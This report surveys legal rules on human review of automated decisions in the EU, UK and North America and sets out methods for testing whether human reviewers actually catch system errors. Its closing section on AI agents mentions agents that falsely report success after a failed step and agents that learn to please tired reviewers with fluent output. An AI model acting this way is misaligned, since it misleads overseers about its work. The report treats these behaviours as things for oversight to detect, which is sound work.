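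The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. For some of those products, the Commission may limit Article 14 and other requirements where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so lawyers may disagree about whether the postponement covers it.

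### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

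In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid all this by having an employee approve each output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, and it told her the score but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

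If the Court had accepted that argument, the woman could not have found out why she had been refused a loan. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the refusal because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender could not have explained the score because it had never seen the calculation. Nobody disputed that a computer produced the score or that Article 22 covers loan refusals (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The remaining question was whether a score could be a decision.

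According to a case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Court's reasons, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, were that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" and that treating the score as mere preparation would have let companies circumvent Article 22.

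### The official who nearly always agrees

The ruling involved two companies, so it isn't certain how it applies to an agency that both calculates a score and decides the case, but the reasoning fits. If an official refuses a benefit almost every time the score is poor, a claimant can argue that the score was the decision and the official's signature was a formality. If that argument succeeded, the agency would need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants.

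Overall agreement is the wrong figure for judging this. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 claims with a system that flags 40 as invalid, and officials in both pay all 960 claims it clears.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims refused | 39 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Agreement with the system, all claims | 99.9% | 98% |
| Agreement with the system, flagged claims | 97.5% | 50% |

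Both offices appear to agree with the system nearly all the time, but only the first resembles the lender in the SCHUFA case, because a flag in that office almost always leads to a refusal.

Even the first office may have done nothing wrong. If 39 of the 40 flags were correct, a careful official would have refused exactly those 39 claims. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), allowed for this in 2019 in a view quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with outputs and also can't show that they genuinely assessed them.

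The two tests can give different answers because the ICO's depends on the official's effort and the Court's on the score's influence. An official who studies every file but trusts a very good score may pass the first and fail the second. The human-first order would help her pass both. If, in most of those 39 cases, she had recorded "refuse" before seeing the flag, she could show that she had assessed the claims and that the flag had not decided them. The Polish clerks who changed well under 1% of profiles had no such record, and would have struggled to pass either test.

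Regulators have imposed large fines under Article 22, but not yet in a case involving an official like this one. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. The authority found these decisions fully automated, so the case doesn't show how much human checking would have been enough.

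### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The government can also specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

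Failing the test now has milder consequences. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An operator may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

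The annotated statute in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) shows that the same definition has applied fully to law enforcement since February 2026. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so an officer could approve every output without reading it and the decisions would still not count as entirely automated.

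The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where she can affect it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. All this must happen in every case before the decision takes effect, and the operator should keep a record of it.

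The ICO rules out occasional spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. Under selective automation, the high-confidence cases that the machine handles would therefore be solely automated, even if a person later reviewed a sample of them. The operator could still use this arrangement but would have to give the people in those cases the safeguards.

A decision with enough human involvement to fall outside these provisions may still be subject to others. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in Britain, explains that review determines whether a decision is solely automated, but is also a compliance task itself. Many partly automated decisions will need human review under wider data protection law or public-sector rules.

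The ICO's criteria are not yet final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed in May 2026 and that the ICO promised final guidance for the summer. But in November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

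Practice seems to fall short of even the draft. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Those employers may not be typical, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

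### Rules in the United States and Canada

California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition of human involvement. Its regulations cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A business can show that a person was involved only if she

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
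- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any part of this test, the business must tell people that it uses the technology and usually let them opt out. Instead of an opt-out, it can often offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not cover government agencies.

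US federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train and assess its operators, and provide human oversight. It must also offer people a timely human review where appropriate. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. States including Maryland and Texas are adding human review duties for their own agencies, according to Spatola.

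Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. An agency first rates the system's likely impact on a four-level scale. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision, and the training requirements are stricter.

The federal rules in both countries cover systems that advise a human decision-maker, so an agency can't avoid them just by having a person sign off on the decisions. This is an advantage over the British and Californian rules, which give an organisation a strong reason to describe a reviewer's role as more active than it is.

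### The four choices compared

| Rules | Independence and authority | Order of judgement | What people are shown | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Authority to override, but no separation from the operator | Open | Instructions for the operator, and an explanation for the person affected | Necessary competence and training |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request, which the operator's own staff can provide | Open | Information about the logic for the person affected, under related articles | No specific rule |
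| UK Act and draft guidance | Discretion and authority to change the decision | Open, but review must come before the decision takes effect | Reviewer considers the data behind the decision | Suitable training |
| California | Authority to make or change the decision | Open | Reviewer analyses the output and other relevant information | Must know how to interpret the output |
| US federal memorandum | Human oversight, with review on appeal where appropriate | Open | No specific rule for the decider's screen | Training and assessment |
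| Canadian directive | Person makes the final decision at higher impact levels | Open | Explanation for the person affected | Stricter at higher impact levels |

Leaving the order open is sensible because the evidence on it is mixed. However, some of these definitions seem to assume that the person sees the output and then decides what to do about it. In the hybrid confirmation tree, neither the first person nor the tiebreaker sees the machine's answer. Under a literal reading of California's definition, neither would count as involved, because neither analysed the output. An operator could fix this by having someone review the output after both blind judgements, but that would reintroduce the influence the tree removes. Regulators could make clear that independent judgements combined by a rule also count as human involvement.

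The requirements on authority fit the evidence better, since staff who fear discipline are unlikely to correct a tool's errors. In 2019 the ICO said, as quoted by Data Protection Report, that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding an output. None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, but the draft British guidance expects reviewers to consider the relevant data, and a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly have done so.

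The rules on awareness look weakest, because a general warning about AI errors had little effect when researchers tested it. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort decisions that people formally control. He warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", in which a person is present but does little to protect anyone.

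### Do these mandates make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran one of the early pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, makes a stronger objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that required or encouraged human oversight. He argues that they rely on people to catch errors that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot catch, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use. An agency criticized for its algorithm can reply that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that human gets the blame, even though managers chose the system and a company built it.

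Much, but not all, of the evidence in earlier sections supports Green's first claim. The judge in Dane County seems to have improved on the recommendations she received, and child protection staff in Allegheny County often did not follow wrong scores.

His claim that mandates legitimise bad systems is plausible but harder to test. South Wales Police defended live face recognition partly by pointing to its human check, although this did not persuade the court. Whether a mandate does harm overall depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers reduce this to 8%. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the mandate has helped. But if caseworkers used to be wrong in 6% of cases, and the agency replaced their judgement only because the human check made the system seem acceptable, the mandate has made decisions worse. No study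 described here measures how often each situation occurs.

Defenders of the mandates reply that catching errors is only one reason for involving a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including giving reasons, treating people with dignity and taking responsibility. A claimant who can contest a decision may supply a document that neither the system nor the first official had seen. She can also hold someone responsible for the decision, and that person has to explain it.

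This is a good argument for a right to contest decisions, but a weaker one for having a person review every output. A right to contest helps only those who use it, and in Medicare Advantage very few did. The British Act and Article 22 also let the organisation that made the decision provide the human intervention itself. As for responsibility, it is unfair to blame a reviewer for an error she had no realistic chance of finding. The AI Act places its duties on providers and operators, which can be held responsible instead of her.

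Green would replace the mandates with a duty on agencies to justify using the algorithm at all. They would have to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve the plan before the system went into use. This duty could coexist with a right to contest, but it would be expensive to meet. A small council could not run a trial for every product it buys, so several agencies might have to share the results of one test.

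The US memorandum comes closest to requiring such evidence, because agencies must test high-impact systems and assess the people who operate them. But an agency could meet both requirements by testing the software alone and giving its staff a quiz. In the EU, a regulator could argue that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system, as Article 14 requires, if they miss most of its errors. The Act's technical standards are late, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Their drafters could therefore still require providers to test how many wrong outputs trained users catch.

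## How can an organisation test whether its human check works?

Many organisations count how often their staff override an algorithm, because the software already records it. This count doesn't show whether the staff were right to override it. Nor does a record of accepted and rejected outputs show whether someone reviewed them carefully or rubber-stamped them, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out about AI systems that do scientific work.

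Published research can't show how well an organisation's own staff perform either. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. An organisation therefore has to run its own test, using cases where it knows or can find out the right answer.

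### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 cases and override 80 answers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Right outputs kept | 880 of 900 (97.8%) | 830 of 900 (92.2%) |
| Final accuracy | 94% | 84% |
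| Discrimination (d′) | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| Bias (c) | −0.88 | −1.35 |

Overriding 80 answers at random would on average correct 8 errors and spoil 72 right answers, so B did hardly better than chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. This test would expose someone who never overrides a system known to make mistakes, but A and B would both pass it, because each overrides 8% of answers from a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

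The share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and the share of right outputs they keep are much more useful, provided the organisation looks at both, because a reviewer who rejected everything would correct every error but keep none of the right outputs.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, uses the same two shares to separate discrimination from a general readiness to accept. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice. If H is the share of right outputs that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts, then

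discrimination (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. A discrimination of 0 means she accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and a negative bias means she leans towards accepting. For A, H is 97.8% and F is 40%, so her discrimination is 2.01 − (−0.25) = 2.26.

Measuring judgement and scepticism separately shows whether a new warning or training course has improved people's judgement or only made them more sceptical. If B rejected half of the wrong outputs without getting better at telling them from right ones, she would keep only about 500 of the 900 right ones, and her accuracy would fall from 84% to 55%.

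These figures combine a reviewer's own skill at the task with her response to the output. To isolate her response, the organisation needs to record her first view and count only the cases where that view differed from the output. Measured this way, the people who received advice in the comparison with the hybrid confirmation tree had a discrimination of only about 0.43. Their bias was +0.63, where a positive value means that they leaned towards keeping their own answers.

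### What counts as success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for a successful human check. Either people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people working without AI. A benefits office could meet one criterion and fail the other.

| | System alone | Staff alone | Staff with system | Better than the system? | No worse than staff alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
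| Normal operation | 90% | 80% | 86% | No | Yes |
| After a faulty update | 60% | 80% | 70% | Yes | No |

An organisation that could let the system decide alone can measure what its reviewers add by comparing their decisions with the system's. In normal operation, this office would make four more correct decisions per 100 without its reviewers, but it might still keep them to catch rare, serious errors or because the law requires it.

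The comparison with unaided staff is better for deciding whether to use the system at all, and for testing what happens when it fails. After the faulty update, the reviewers repair some of the damage, but claimants would have done better if the office had switched the system off.

An organisation should choose its criterion before it sees the results, or it may pick one it has already met. When some errors do much more harm than others, it should compare total harm instead of accuracy.

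### Planting errors

A good system makes few mistakes, so measuring how many of them staff catch can take a long time. Airports have an extreme version of this problem because security staff hardly ever see a real bomb. Many therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this also helps screeners do their job. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planted ones give them feedback they would otherwise lack.

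Other organisations could copy some of the rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). As they stood in January 2020, the rules required that screeners get no hint that a planted image was coming. After a screener reported or missed the image, a message had to tell her about the test and show her the image. The system had to store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and the authorities had to check that the images were realistic and up to date.

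*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images were more likely to catch the real items. Overall, however, screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted images. Scores on planted errors are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for predicting how many real errors staff will catch.

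Unrealistic images may partly explain the gap. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. An office that plants errors should imitate mistakes its system has made, and replace any planted error that nearly everyone catches.

The number of errors to plant depends on how precise the answer must be. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence,

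number of planted errors = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected catch rate. Estimating a catch rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points takes 96 planted errors, and to within 5 points takes 384. If a reviewer handles 40 cases a day and one in 50 is a plant, she will need 120 working days to see 96 of them. A team can produce an answer much sooner, but only about the team as a whole. The errors should also vary, because planting the same one 96 times would show only how well staff catch that one.

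Comparing individual screeners takes more images. Buser and colleagues calculated that each screener had to see 93 images in the first six months for at least 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. In the last six months, when many screeners were close to a perfect score, the number was 189. They recommend at least 80% if a poor score has consequences for the screener, which took an average of 214 images.

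The airport's data also had no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who reported every bag would have got a perfect score. An office that plants errors to test its staff should also check how many correct outputs they reject.

A planted weapon is only an image, and the screener looks at the bag again without it after the test. Planting an error in a real patient's scan is much riskier, because a cancer may go untreated if the radiologist accepts a false all-clear and nobody cancels it in time. It is safer to plant complete cases, invented or long closed, that cannot trigger a letter, payment or treatment. Adding an innocent person's photograph to a live police search is unacceptable, even if the operator intends to reveal the test quickly. Invented cases take staff time away from real people, so a busy emergency department should run these tests outside clinical shifts.

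Planted errors can also harm the staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends them but warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to appraise people. Staff may also learn to spot the planted errors instead of real ones. The operator should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when, and should respond to a missed one with a break, a change of task or more training.

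### Hiding outputs and reviewing cases again

An operator can measure how well staff do without the system by hiding its output in a random share of cases, much as the Dane County trial did with its printout. Planted errors don't measure this. If the system still runs in the background, the operator can compare the system's accuracy, the staff's accuracy without it and their accuracy with it on similar cases. Those three measurements are enough to check both success criteria.

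Small differences take many cases to detect. If staff are right in 80% of cases without the output and 85% with it, the operator needs about 900 cases with the output and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Hiding a good output from staff may harm the people whose cases they decide without it. To avoid this, the operator could ask staff to record a first view in a random sample of cases and then show them the output before they decide. The first views may be a little careless, since staff know that help is coming. If using the system has weakened their skills, either comparison will make the system look more helpful than it is.

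An operator can find out which decisions were right through blind re-review, in which a second person decides a random sample of finished cases without seeing the output or the original decision. The sample must include outputs that staff accepted, because any errors they missed are among those. In the earlier example, A and B each accepted 920 outputs, of which 40 (about 4%) were wrong for A and 90 (about 10%) for B. Rechecking 300 accepted outputs from each would usually reveal the difference.

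But the second person also makes mistakes. If she is wrong in 5% of cases, she will dispute 38 of the 40 wrong outputs that A accepted, but also 44 of the 880 right ones. More than half of her objections would be mistaken, so a third person should settle the disputes before the operator counts any of them as errors.

### What timing logs can show

Most software records when someone opens and closes a case, so timing logs cost almost nothing. Very short times, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, can rule out a proper check, but longer times aren't proof that the reviewer made one.

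In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results. They averaged 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap does not mean that spending longer would have revealed the other defects.

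Participants' confidence ratings would have been a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed it. Keystroke counts would also have been misleading, because participants spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading the code.

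Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise for complicated cases. Either could mean that people are paying less attention, but falling times could also mean that they have become better at the work. The operator could use planted errors to find out which. It should not set a target for review time, because staff can meet one by leaving a case open without reviewing it.

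### When nobody knows the right answer

An organisation can plant errors that staff should catch whatever the best decision would be, such as a score calculated from someone else's record or a summary that cites a document missing from the file. This works even when nobody knows the correct decision, as with bail, where courts see the outcome only for defendants they release. Staff who catch the errors are reading the file, although their judgement may still be poor.

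The organisation could also ask several experts to rate the possible decisions in advance, as the researchers did in the sepsis experiment. Where experts disagree, it should count a decision as an error only if nearly all of them reject it.

A third option is to measure how much the output influences staff. The organisation could give caseworkers the same invented file with different scores, chosen at random. If 30% would investigate the family when the score is 5 and 70% when it is 15, the score has a large effect. This doesn't show that the effect is too large, since a valid score may contain useful information. But if the file makes clear that the score is wrong, for example because it counts a report about a different family, a gap that large suggests that the check isn't working. The organisation could also test for unfair treatment by changing only the family's apparent ethnicity.

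### Noticing that a system is getting worse

An organisation needs to repeat its tests because systems change and individual decision-makers rarely notice, as the heart-sound experiment found. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for signals, which people can detect only if the signals are accessible and arrive in time. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has no access to most of them. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice a decline in a system's performance because they can track changes across many patients, such as a shift in how common a condition is.

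An operator that records first views could count each week how often they differ from the output. Suppose staff and system normally disagree in 15% of 400 weekly cases, or 60. The standard deviation, a measure of how much this number varies by chance, is

√(400 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 7

An alarm set at 82 disagreements a week, about three standard deviations above normal, would rarely go off by chance. If a faulty update raised the disagreement rate to 22%, or 88 cases a week, the alarm would probably go off in the first week. To detect a slow decline, the operator would need to compare totals over several months. The count also misses faults that make the system and the staff wrong about the same cases. It works less well if staff don't record their own view before seeing the system's output, because they may repeat its errors.

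The operator should also rerun a fixed set of old cases with known answers after every software update. This can reveal changes in the software but not in the cases, such as a new type of scanner or a new kind of fraud, so the operator also needs to check a sample of recent decisions. It should look at the results for different groups separately, because a system could start making more errors about recent migrants while its overall accuracy barely changed. Someone must have the authority to suspend the system, preferably under limits agreed in advance.

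### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps. It might read a benefit claim, request documents and draft a decision. One person may supervise several agents and have no time to check everything they do, so the operator needs to know what share of all errors she catches:

overall catch rate = share of errors in the work she checks × share of those errors she catches

Suppose the agents finish 400 tasks a day and a reviewer can properly check 80. If she picks them at random and catches 60% of the errors in them, she catches 12% of all errors. If a warning system sends her the 80 most doubtful tasks, these contain 70% of the errors, and she still catches 60% of the errors she sees, she catches 42% of all errors.

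A method called READY, described in *READY or Not* (2026), treats human review as a limited resource. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two systems needed different amounts of human review, 39.2% and 29.6%, to reach the same 76% reliability target, although their unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. If those percentages refer to tasks, the second system would need 960 fewer reviews per 10,000 tasks. An organisation that compared only the systems' accuracy would miss this difference.

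Checking an agent's final output may not be enough, because agents sometimes report success after a step has failed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary with the log of what it did, and giving the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure. They also warn against treating human approval as proof of good work when training agents. A tired reviewer may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and an agent trained on her approvals may learn to produce more output like that.

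Reviewers of AI agents probably need to be good at the underlying work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if alertness fades that fast, operators who plant errors to keep reviewers alert, as airports do, will need to plant them often.
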